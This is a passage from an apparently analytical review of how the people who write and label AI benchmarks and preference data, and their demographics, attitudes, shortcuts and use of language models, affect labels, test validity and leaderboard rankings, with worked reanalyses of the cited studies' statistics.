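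The way companies buy preference data helps to explain why so little is on record about who made the labels. Lambert describes laboratories contracting with data vendors, who organise the workforce and often include default terms that forbid the buyer to publish the results. The two sides agree on long, detailed instructions. A typical small contract is worth around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The first weeks are for calibration, and the laboratory expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The labels it keeps therefore reflect the laboratory's idea of a good judgement as well as the annotators' own, and readers could not tell this from the number of annotators alone.

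Companies also collect preferences from people using their products, by showing two responses and asking which is better or by offering a thumbs-up button. These raters are whichever users chose to respond, not a sample recruited to represent a wider group. For most leading systems, outsiders can't find out how many paid annotators took part, where they lived, how the vendor chose them, or what share of the comparisons came from users or from other models.

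### Crowdworkers who hand the work to a model

Even a complete record of recruitment is misleading if the people hired used a language model to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested for this around the start of June 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid workers a dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries, using summaries that people had written for a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier was 99 per cent accurate on examples held back from training.

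The classifier then judged 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It marked 21 of them, or 46 per cent, as more likely than not to be machine-written. At a stricter threshold of 98 per cent probability, it marked 15, or 33 per cent. The much-quoted range of 33 to 46 per cent comes from those two thresholds and leaves out sampling error. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals stretch from 20 to 61 per cent. Keystroke logs showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human at the stricter threshold, which gives some reassurance about the method.

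In July 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the exercise on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and tried to discourage workers from using language models. They first estimated, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), that about a third of 168 workers had used one. They then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task. Estimated use was 27.6 per cent with no restrictions, and fell to 15.9 per cent when workers were directly asked not to use a model and the abstract was shown as an image to prevent copying. Asking people to use their own words, without mentioning language models, made little difference.

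Annotators' own accounts are not reliable either. The team had strong evidence that 31 workers had used ChatGPT, because they had finished impossibly fast or pasted in fragments of its interface, but only 11 of them admitted it. An ordinary quality check would also have missed the machine-written summaries. Summaries classed as machine-written kept 40 per cent of the abstracts' key terms, against 31 per cent for those classed as human, so a developer who rewarded completeness would have favoured them. They were also much more alike. The direct request had a drawback too, as people who complied produced summaries with fewer key terms.

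These rates are no longer current, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to date quickly. Even in 2023, tools were appearing that could read images or work without copying and pasting, which would defeat the best countermeasures. The rates also come from a writing task, where a model saves a worker the most effort. Most preference data consists of choices between two responses, and neither study measured how often people delegate those choices to a model. Where a model did write the "human" references, a high agreement score may partly show that a system writes like that model. A later section reports measurements of this effect.

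### Machine-made tests in Icelandic

For smaller languages, developers often translate an English benchmark by machine or have a language model write the questions. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked samples from 12 Icelandic test sets. Three of them, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, marked each item as valid, flawed (a grammatical slip, for example) or severely flawed (a wrong answer or bad machine translation, for example). The table shows the test sets that nobody had systematically corrected by hand. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and, like kappa, allows for chance.

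| Test set | How it was made | Items checked | Valid | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | 0% | 0.22 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | under 10% | 0.31 |
| ARC, EuroEval version | Machine translation | 112 | 20% | 0.39 |
| ARC, Miðeind version | Machine translation with local names | 112 | 55% | 0.61 |
| MultiWikiQA | Questions written by a model | 250 | under 50% | 0.71 |

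The low alpha for HellaSwag comes from disagreement over whether items were flawed or severely flawed, as none of the three raters called any item valid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, but 37 per cent of items were severely flawed in one version and 7 per cent in the other. Recording which model translated them would therefore not have helped a user decide which version to trust. Even in the better version, the model apparently followed the instruction to use local names by changing Louis Pasteur to Louis Guðmundsson.

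Test sets that people had translated or corrected were generally better. The sample from WinoGrande, a commonsense test that people had translated and adapted, contained no severely flawed items. GPT-4o wrote the initial questions for IcelandicQA, but people checked and corrected them, and the test set was much better than MultiWikiQA.

Labels can be wrong even when native speakers wrote the text. ScaLA, a grammar test, labels real sentences correct and creates "incorrect" ones by deleting a word or swapping two adjacent words. Some of the altered Icelandic sentences are still grammatical, so a system that judges them correctly is marked wrong. Much of the source text is transcribed parliamentary debate, where the note "Speaker rings" can interrupt a sentence labelled correct.

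The raters knew which sets were machine-made and had a thesis about those sets, which may have made them stricter. Their categories mix false answers with clumsy language, though a model may still answer correctly when the language is clumsy. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure whether the flaws change the ranking of models.

Their most telling example is Belebele, a reading test whose developers state that experts fluent in English and the target language produced it without machine translation. In one Icelandic item, the answer options are all countries or similar places, but the correct one, Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues infer that the translators used machine translation for at least part of the work. A system that translates the word back into English can still find the answer, but someone reading the Icelandic as written will see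 that the right country is missing. Belebele's documented provenance looks better than that of most benchmarks, and its statement about expert translators would earn a point for annotator visibility on Nayeem and Rafiei's scale.

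## How much annotators' backgrounds change their labels

The missing details about annotators matter only if different people would have given different labels. Researchers have tested this mainly on offence, politeness and safety, and their findings seem to conflict. Some studies find clear differences between groups of annotators, while others find that a person's age, gender, race and education barely help predict their labels. Several of these studies analyse the same ratings, so the conflict comes mostly from differences in what they measure.

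### Differences between groups

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared existing reference labels with the judgements of 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries. It used 300 items from Social Chemistry, a dataset on how acceptable various actions are, and 300 from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments unpaid to learn about themselves. For each demographic group, the team averaged the ratings of each item and correlated those averages with the dataset's labels. A correlation of 1 would mean the averages rise and fall exactly in line with the labels.

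| Group | Ratings (Social Chemistry) | Correlation | Ratings (Dynahate) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
| Lived longest in "Confucian" countries | 528 | 0.75 | 154 | 0.47 |
| Lived longest in Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 65 | 0.39 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 3,622 | 0.70 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 1,020 | 0.46 |
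| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 1,831 | 0.69 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 287 | 0.56 |
| College education | 4,489 | 0.74 | 2,383 | 0.66 |
| Aged 20–30 | 4,066 | 0.74 | 2,114 | 0.65 |
| Aged 30–40 | 870 | 0.66 | 419 | 0.48 |

The labels in both datasets are generally closest to the judgements of people from English-speaking countries, White people, the college-educated and people in their twenties. Santy and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern in GPT-4 and other models that newer ones have since replaced.

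Part of each gap comes from group size. Each Social Chemistry item received about 28 ratings from people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, but only about one from Latin Americans. One person's rating is a noisy estimate of a group's view, and noise lowers a correlation. Comparing native and non-native English speakers is fairer, because they gave about 24 and 7 ratings per item. Given how well each group agreed internally, the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average predicts that noise alone would lower the correlation from 0.76 to about 0.70, but the observed correlation is 0.62. On Dynahate, noise would lower it from 0.70 to about 0.55, but the observed correlation is 0.46. This leaves a gap of roughly 0.09 in both datasets, in the same direction as the raw gap but much smaller.

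Santy and colleagues also suggest that a dataset's labels tend to match the judgements of people like its annotators, but their figures only partly support this. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely White, college-educated American women in their thirties. Its labels correlate well with the judgements of White and college-educated people, but hardly better with women's (0.74) than with men's (0.73), and less well with those of people in their thirties than of people in their twenties. Santy's team also chose items likely to divide opinion, and the volunteers were self-selected, so the correlations don't represent whole datasets or whole populations.

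Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited paid annotators whose sex, age and race matched the United States population. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people across four tasks. In one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White annotators did and 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men and women did not differ measurably.

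In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails, some of them rewritten to sound more polite. Black annotators rated the same emails 0.13 points more polite than White annotators did. People with a college degree rated them 0.15 points less polite than people who had only finished high school did. Women's and men's ratings differed by only 0.04 points.

The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier dataset, Ruddit. These scores correlated at 0.66 with the average ratings of White annotators but only at about 0.4 with those of Black or Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that Ruddit's own annotators were probably White, but group size is enough to explain the difference. Each comment received about nine ratings, so a representative sample would include around six White raters and one Black rater. Because annotators agree so little on this task,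 using one rater instead of six would by itself reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided uneven coverage by having 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After the team removed 19 people for careless work, every conversation still had 104 judgements. The team also compared how far the members of each racial group agreed with one another. Latine raters agreed most by a chance-corrected coefficient, while White raters agreed most when the team counted how many chose the most popular answer. Neither result shows that one group found the conversations less safe than another.

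### Small shares of the variation

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the variation in labels comes from the annotators and how much from the texts. The data are 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish, and six people labelled each one as sexist or not. The statistical model includes a separate baseline for each tweet and each annotator, and estimates what demographic traits add.

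The paper attributes 92 per cent of the variation to the tweets and concludes that demographic factors account for no more than 8 per cent. But according to the variances it reports, the tweets alone account for about 79 per cent, which is still by far the largest share. The 92 per cent also includes individual differences between annotators (13 per cent) and language (less than 1 per cent). The remaining 8 per cent is the model's allowance for chance in a yes-or-no label, not a measure of demographic influence.

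In the same model, Black annotators have 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of labelling a tweet sexist, though this difference is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. But annotators living in Africa have only 0.06 times the odds of those living in Europe, and multiplying the two figures gives a Black annotator in Africa about a third of the odds of a White annotator in Europe. The model includes no term for how race and region combine, and if most of the Black annotators lived in Africa, there was little data to separate the two effects.

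Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict the rating that a particular annotator would give a particular text. They combined five datasets, including the POPQUORN ratings and DICES, with 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people in total. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

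When the test contained new texts but annotators the model had examples from, demographic details improved the predictions a little, and the annotator's identification number improved them far more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For annotators the model had no examples from, demographic details barely improved on predictions made from the text alone.

The team then looked at why the details had helped with familiar annotators. The gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Black man in his sixties with a college degree. Common combinations showed no consistent gain. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual annotators, rather than learning how a group tends to label.

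This is good evidence that demographic profiles are poor substitutes for a person's own record, but the test could easily miss a small difference between groups. For offensiveness, the model that predicted new annotators' ratings was trained on only 183 people. The score also counts only exact matches on a five-point scale, and a shift of 0.3 points will seldom change which rating is the best guess. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found the opposite, that demographic details improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

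### Why both findings can hold

Suppose two equally large groups rate the offensiveness of many comments from 1 to 5. The average rating is 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second. Within each group, people's averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, so roughly two thirds fall within 0.6 of their group's average. The comments also vary in offensiveness, with a standard deviation of 0.9. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the groups is about as large as the gap between Black and White annotators in POPQUORN.

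| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Variation between people that group membership explains | 6% |
| Chance that a random member of the second group gives higher ratings than a random member of the first | 64% |
| Reduction in the typical error when predicting a person's average from their group | 3% |
| Comments with an average of 3 or more from a large panel of the first group | 13% |
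| Comments with an average of 3 or more from a large panel of the second group | 22% |

Knowing an annotator's group helps very little in predicting that person's ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a few of the person's earlier ratings help much more.

For a benchmark, the important figure is the difference between the averages. If the developers label a comment offensive whenever its average rating reaches 3, a large panel from the second group will label about nine more comments in every hundred offensive than a large panel from the first. A system that labels exactly as the first panel does will score 100 per cent against that panel's labels and between 91 and 92 per cent against the other's. Like any bias that annotators share, the gap does not shrink with more labels. Reweighting labels by group, a correction discussed in a later section, could change a benchmark's average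 without making the benchmark represent a particular person any better.

If the developers hire only five people from each group to label everything, however, the choice of individuals affects the panels' averages more than the group they come from. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.38, which is larger than the gap of 0.3 between the groups.

The same reasoning makes the odds ratio of 5.5 in the sexism study less startling. Averaged over all the tweets, the model's variances imply a gap of only about 10 percentage points. An odds ratio of 5.5 would raise an even chance of the label "sexist" to 85 per cent, but on most tweets in that model the outcome is close to certain either way, so multiplying the odds changes little. When Mohammadi and colleagues fitted a simpler model, without separate levels for tweets and annotators, the odds ratio for Black annotators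 was 1.24, which would raise an even chance by about 5 points. Individuals with the same demographic traits also differ widely. By the fuller model's figures, if one Black and one White annotator are chosen at random, the Black annotator is more inclined to label tweets sexist about 70 per cent of the time.

Wide variation between individuals also makes it harder to be sure that a group difference exists. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the POPQUORN analysis of offensiveness with a separate baseline for each annotator, which Pei and Jurgens had not included. The estimates barely changed, and Black annotators still rated comments about 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators. But the standard error of that difference rose from 0.045 to 0.160, and none of the demographic differences remained statistically significant.

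Each POPQUORN annotator rated about 50 comments for offensiveness. Someone who takes offence easily will give about 50 high ratings, but these are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. The original analysis treated them almost as if they were. With only 262 annotators, the data are consistent with group gaps of the size reported and also with no gap, so the estimates should carry much less weight than one would expect from 13,036 offensiveness ratings. Pei and Jurgens analysed the politeness ratings in the same way, so those estimates should be treated with the same caution.

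### Which texts divide groups

A single average gap also hides differences between texts. In the main part of their study, Maurer and colleagues looked for these differences in four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language, with more than 205,000 ratings by over 8,000 people. They measured over 300 features of each text, such as its length and the number of slurs, and tested whether particular kinds of annotator responded differently to those features. Their method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, and they kept only the effects that clearly remained.

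In POPQUORN, no demographic trait passed this test alone, but two combinations of an annotator trait and a text feature did. The number of hateful words had little effect on younger annotators' ratings and a larger effect the older the annotator was. Men and women also responded differently to comments that name people, such as politicians. Older annotators could therefore give noticeably different labels to a benchmark full of slurs, but might not to one of politely worded prejudice.

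D3CODE, a dataset with annotators from many countries, was large enough to check whether such patterns recur. The researchers split its 4,309 annotators at random into two groups with similar backgrounds and analysed each group separately. About 40 per cent of the effects that remained depended on both the annotator's traits and the wording of the text. Women, for example, tended to give higher toxicity ratings to texts containing slurs about prostitution. However, only about half of all the effects appeared in both groups. Annotators from Egypt, for instance, responded distinctively to abusive words in one group but not in the other. So a team that recruits a demographically balanced pool twice can get somewhat different labels, even for the same texts and instructions.

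In a third dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to texts with many slang words and misspellings, but the researchers found that this was an accident of how the texts were assigned. More Hindu annotators had happened to receive such texts, and they tended to rate them as not hateful. A system trained on those labels could learn to treat misspelling as a sign that a text is harmless.

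Combinations of traits also matter, although few studies have enough people to examine them. In Measuring Hate Speech, neither age nor political ideology had a clear effect alone, but older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives and higher ratings among strong liberals. Averaging over ideology would cancel most of this difference and make age look irrelevant. Santy and colleagues calculated correlations for one trait at a time, so their results can't show whether, say, older Black women differ from what the separate figures for age, race and gender suggest.

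### Attitudes and political views

When researchers have compared attitudes with demographics, attitudes have usually predicted labels better. Across the four datasets, Maurer and colleagues found that only attitudes mattered consistently on their own. In D3CODE, the attitude was the importance a person places on protecting others from harm, measured with a questionnaire on moral values. People who scored higher on it rated comments as more toxic in both halves of the data.

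In the fourth dataset, of social media comments, the strongest predictors were whether the annotator thought a particular comment should be removed and whether they were happy to see it. This is weak evidence for the importance of attitudes in general, because asking whether a comment should be removed is close to asking again how toxic it is, and we would expect the answers to match.

Annotators' political views can raise or lower their toxicity ratings, depending on the text. According to a summary by Maurer and colleagues, Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic and texts in African American English as more toxic. If many of the annotators were conservative, a system could gain points both by overlooking the prejudice and by penalising the dialect, which is a feature of style. In a 2024 study of sexism and misogyny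 labels, Jiang and colleagues also found that attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics.

Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) report more mixed results in *That is Unacceptable*. They asked 57 students, activists and researchers to rate how unacceptable YouTube comments about six celebrities were, on a scale from 1 to 4. They used a questionnaire on moral values to divide these annotators into two clusters, one of which gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Cluster membership was not significantly related to gender, age or occupation, so moral outlook was not simply a stand-in for demographics.

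Both clusters gave the same average rating, 2.03, and differed only on particular celebrities. For comments about Ellen DeGeneres, accused of bullying her staff, the averages were 2.05 and 2.27. For comments about Andrew Tate, accused of sexual assault, they were 1.78 and 1.66. A benchmark about either person would therefore show a moral lean that disappears in the average across all six celebrities. The gap between the clusters was wider than the gap between men and women for three of the celebrities and narrower for the other three, so moral outlook mattered no more than gender in this study. With only 16 people in the smaller cluster, any of these differences could be chance.

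### Factual and expert questions

Most of the evidence so far is about what people find offensive. When a question has a correct answer, a difference between groups means that one group makes more mistakes or that the scoring favours the way one group answers.

POPQUORN includes one task of this kind. In it, 459 people each answered ten questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a passage, unless the passage contains no answer. Pei and Jurgens scored each response from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with SQuAD's reference answers. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education. Compared with Asian annotators, White annotators scored 0.06 lower, Black annotators 0.09 lower and Hispanic annotators 0.15 lower. People in their early fifties scored 0.12 higher than the youngest group. Pei and Jurgens relate the racial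 gaps to unequal schooling, though they could not test that explanation with their survey. Their analysis again did not account for differences in individual ability, so the true uncertainty is larger than they report.

Annotators can also find the right answer and still lose points on the overlap score. When Pei and Jurgens inspected errors, they found that people had mostly located the right answer but highlighted too much text around it. If the reference answer has two words and an annotator highlights those two plus two more, the score is 0.67 instead of 1. They also examined 50 questions on which the annotators' combined answer got less than a perfect score. In eight of them, the annotators were right and the SQuAD reference was wrong. Some of the gap between groups may therefore come from whether people answer as tersely as SQuAD's annotators did, which has little to do with how well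 they read.

Besides the 104 judgements from the public, each conversation in DICES has a safety label from a specialist in the developers' own organisation. Five other specialists checked that label. It differed from the public's majority on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent of all conversations, the specialists said unsafe and most of the public said safe, and in only 4 per cent was it the reverse.

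A system that followed the public's majority on every conversation would therefore score 66 per cent against the specialists' labels. That is a much bigger loss than the eight or nine points in the example above, and it has nothing to do with race or age. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary conversations, because the developers selected conversations meant to provoke unsafe replies. The specialists may have recognised dangers that other people missed, particularly on the questions about misinformation, where a claim can be plainly false. They also belonged to the team that writes the guidelines for such ratings, so some of their extra "unsafe" labels may reflect a company policy stricter than most of the public's own standards.

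## What happens to scores when different people write or label the test

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the people behind a test by replacing those people and scoring the same systems again. Some studies change who writes the questions, and others keep the questions and change who labels the answers.

### Questions from unfamiliar writers

Crowdworkers often write a dataset's questions as well as its answers, and a few prolific workers can account for most of the dataset. Developers who then split the items randomly into training and test sets put the same writers in both. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether systems scored well partly because they had learned particular writers' habits.

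They used three English datasets. OpenBookQA contains 5,457 multiple-choice science questions by 84 writers, CommonsenseQA contains 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge by 132 writers, and MNLI contains 402,517 sentence pairs by 380 writers. For each MNLI pair, a worker read one sentence (the premise) and wrote another (the hypothesis) that was definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral), or was definitely not true (contradiction). The system has to predict the label. The team trained BERT, a strong language model at the time, on each dataset.

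Adding the writer's identification number to every item raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6 to 55.3, could easily be chance (p = 0.12). An identification number carries no information about science or logic, so it should help only if writers have habits connected with the right answer.

Systems don't normally receive such a number, so the team next tested whether BERT could recognise the five most prolific writers from their text alone. They measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition and falls with missed items and false attributions. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. It scored 0.8 for the person who wrote 24 per cent of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the writers of MNLI.

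Finally, they tested BERT on writers whose work it had not been trained on. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with a random split of the same size. Each cell gives the range over five tests.

| Dataset | One prolific writer held out | Five occasional writers held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
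| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The 23-point drop comes from a test of only about 44 questions, so its exact size is unreliable. But accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by at least 12 points for all five groups of occasional writers, which is hard to explain by chance.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the held-out writers had simply written harder questions. They moved 10, 20 or 30 per cent of a prolific writer's items from the test set into the training set, and removed other training items to keep its size constant. Accuracy should rise quickly if the problem was BERT's unfamiliarity with the writer, but change little if the questions were hard in themselves. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, it rose by 10 to 20 points for every prolific writer, even those whose questions had been easier than average. The experiment can't separate the effect of a writer's phrasing from that of their favourite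 subjects, since training on either would help.

On MNLI, moving items made little difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that BERT was less sensitive to any one writer because the dataset is large and the work was spread more evenly among its writers. Without the most prolific writer, the training data would still contain about 364,000 examples from 379 other people. Yet the identification numbers had raised accuracy on MNLI, so its writers had habits. If they share most of those habits, a model can learn from 379 people how to predict the 380th. A test on new writers from the same pool will then not reveal that the model relies on those habits.

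### Habits that a whole pool shares

A year earlier, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, had found such shared habits by hiding the premise, without which there is no way to judge whether the hypothesis follows. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, a test now known as a *hypothesis-only baseline*. The classifier was right on 67.0 per cent of SNLI, an older dataset made in the same way, and on 53.9 and 52.3 per cent of MNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35 per cent of the time.

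The workers had taken similar shortcuts. To contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she was not taking money for them. Words such as "nobody" and "never" therefore point to contradiction. Workers often wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose, and entailed ones by replacing "dog" with "animal". Some of this may come from the instructions, which used a caption about two dogs in a field as an example. The entailed sentence mentioned "animals outdoors", and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick".

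These labels can all be correct. A system that has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction gets the right answer by recognizing how crowdworkers tend to write contradictions. Its score can equal its true accuracy on the test and still overstate how well it would do on sentences written by other people.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into those the simple classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best full system they tested scored 93.4 per cent on the first group and 72.7 per cent on the second. On MNLI, it scored 87.6 and 64.1 per cent. Some of that gap is expected, because items that mislead one classifier may be harder for any system. But the system scored well above chance on the second group too, so it was not relying on the cues alone.

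*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested a hypothesis-only baseline on ten datasets, and on six of them it beat always guessing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

### Cues in newer models and benchmarks

MNLI's cues still help current models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from the test items and measured how much above-chance accuracy eight language models kept. The seven that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 70 per cent of it on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, whose writers had been trying to fool strong models.

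The models might have memorised MNLI, so the researchers had two other language models write new items from recent Wikipedia text, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 that avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the items that avoided the cues. With the text intact, the models scored 93 to 98 per cent on those items, so they can evidently draw the inference, but a high score on MNLI doesn't show whether they did.

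In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small language model to choose the right option without seeing the question (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025).

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
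| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU with wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make the problem worse. Models share some writing habits. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses written by one model did much better on hypotheses written by other models than on those written by people.

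A model that answers correctly without seeing the question can still be using some of the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning of models that had only the options and found that they often tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, when a model did this and chose correctly, the question it inferred matched the real one 83 per cent of the time.

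In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) counted an item as flawed only if models answered it from the options without reconstructing the question. This criterion reduced the share of TruthfulQA items counted as suspect from 83 to 6 per cent. Removing such items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models. However, a trained classifier may exploit statistical patterns that never appear in a model's written reasoning.

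Wrong options that are easy to eliminate also help some models more than others. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined the options of five questions about the same passage, so that models could no longer find the answer by eliminating a few weak ones. On QuALITY, a reading test, the strongest model lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24. The model gpt-oss-120b went from 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B to 2 points behind.

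### Experts and crowdworkers judging the same responses

Changing the labellers while keeping the items fixed requires separate labels from two pools. In MultiPref, a preference dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used these labels to see what difference the choice of pool makes, and did the same with MT-Bench, where the pools are the benchmark's authors and recruited experts.

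| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons on which each pool was unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Pools gave different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Pools named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The different labels include cases where one pool chose a winner and the other called a tie. Jha restricted the main analysis to unanimous pools because a pool of two has no majority when its members disagree. On the full MultiPref dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent, depending on the rule for settling splits. The lowest figure comes from counting every split as a tie, and covers the same 265 or so comparisons as the 9.2 per cent, but divided by all 10,461. One hypothetical rule also moved four of the six models, which Jha attributes to an imbalance in how often each side of a comparison won.

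The rankings can stay the same because many individual disagreements cancel out when averaged. The disagreements may not cancel out when a reward model is trained on the labels, since each comparison affects the model separately.

### When a change of pool reorders a leaderboard

Six models with identical rankings may say more about the gaps between those models than about the annotators. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. For two models to swap places, the difference between their shifts has to exceed the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. If the differences follow a normal distribution,

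P(swap) = Φ(−gap / 2.6)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A gap of 4 points then has about a 6 per cent chance of reversing, and a gap of 0.8 points has a 38 per cent chance.

A leaderboard with *K* models has *K* − 1 neighbouring pairs. If each pair swaps independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*K* − 1). Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the 20-point range of the real leaderboard.

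| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that some pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

Resampling the actual comparisons also displaced at least one model 28 per cent of the time, and Jha takes this match with the formula as support for the rest of the table. The match looks accidental, because the formula's 28 per cent assumes even gaps of 4 points, while the real gaps are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With the real gaps, the formula gives a 38 per cent chance of a swap for the pair separated by 0.8 points alone, and about a 60 per cent chance of at least one swap across all five gaps. Resampling keeps the same annotators' labels on each comparison, so it doesn't simulate hiring a new pool.

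The estimate also depends heavily on the 2.6-point figure, which comes from only six models. If the true figure were half as large, the chance of at least one swap among ten models would fall from 0.86 to about a third. Even so, the closer together the scores on a leaderboard are, the less we can infer about its ranking from six models whose order didn't change.

### How much of the disagreement could be noise

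Two experts judging the same MultiPref comparison disagree 50.1 per cent of the time. With so much disagreement within a pool, two pairs of annotators would often differ even if both came from the same population. Jha does not report the obvious control, which is to shuffle the four annotators on each comparison into two random pairs and count the differences again.

For a rough calculation of how much it matters, suppose experts and crowdworkers judge in exactly the same way. On half of the comparisons, each annotator has an 80 per cent chance of choosing one response, a 10 per cent chance of choosing the other and a 10 per cent chance of calling a tie. On the other half, the chances are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they reproduce the experts' rate of agreement and the share of comparisons on which both pools are unanimous.

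| | MultiPref | Two identical pools |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Both pools are unanimous | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Unanimous pools give different labels | 23.6% | 18.1% |
| Unanimous pools name opposite winners | 9.2% | 7.5% |

Ordinary noise could therefore explain most of the main reported disagreement. The calculation assumes that crowdworkers agree with one another as often as experts do. Other probabilities would give somewhat different results, so the calculation can't replace the missing control.

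The shifts in win rate are better evidence that the pools differ. If the six models appear equally often, each takes part in about 3,500 comparisons. Independent disagreements at the rate Jha found with the main tie-breaking rule would move a win rate by about 1 point, compared with the observed 1.9. But annotators who label many comparisons apply the same personal tastes to each one, as the previous section described, which would make chance shifts larger.

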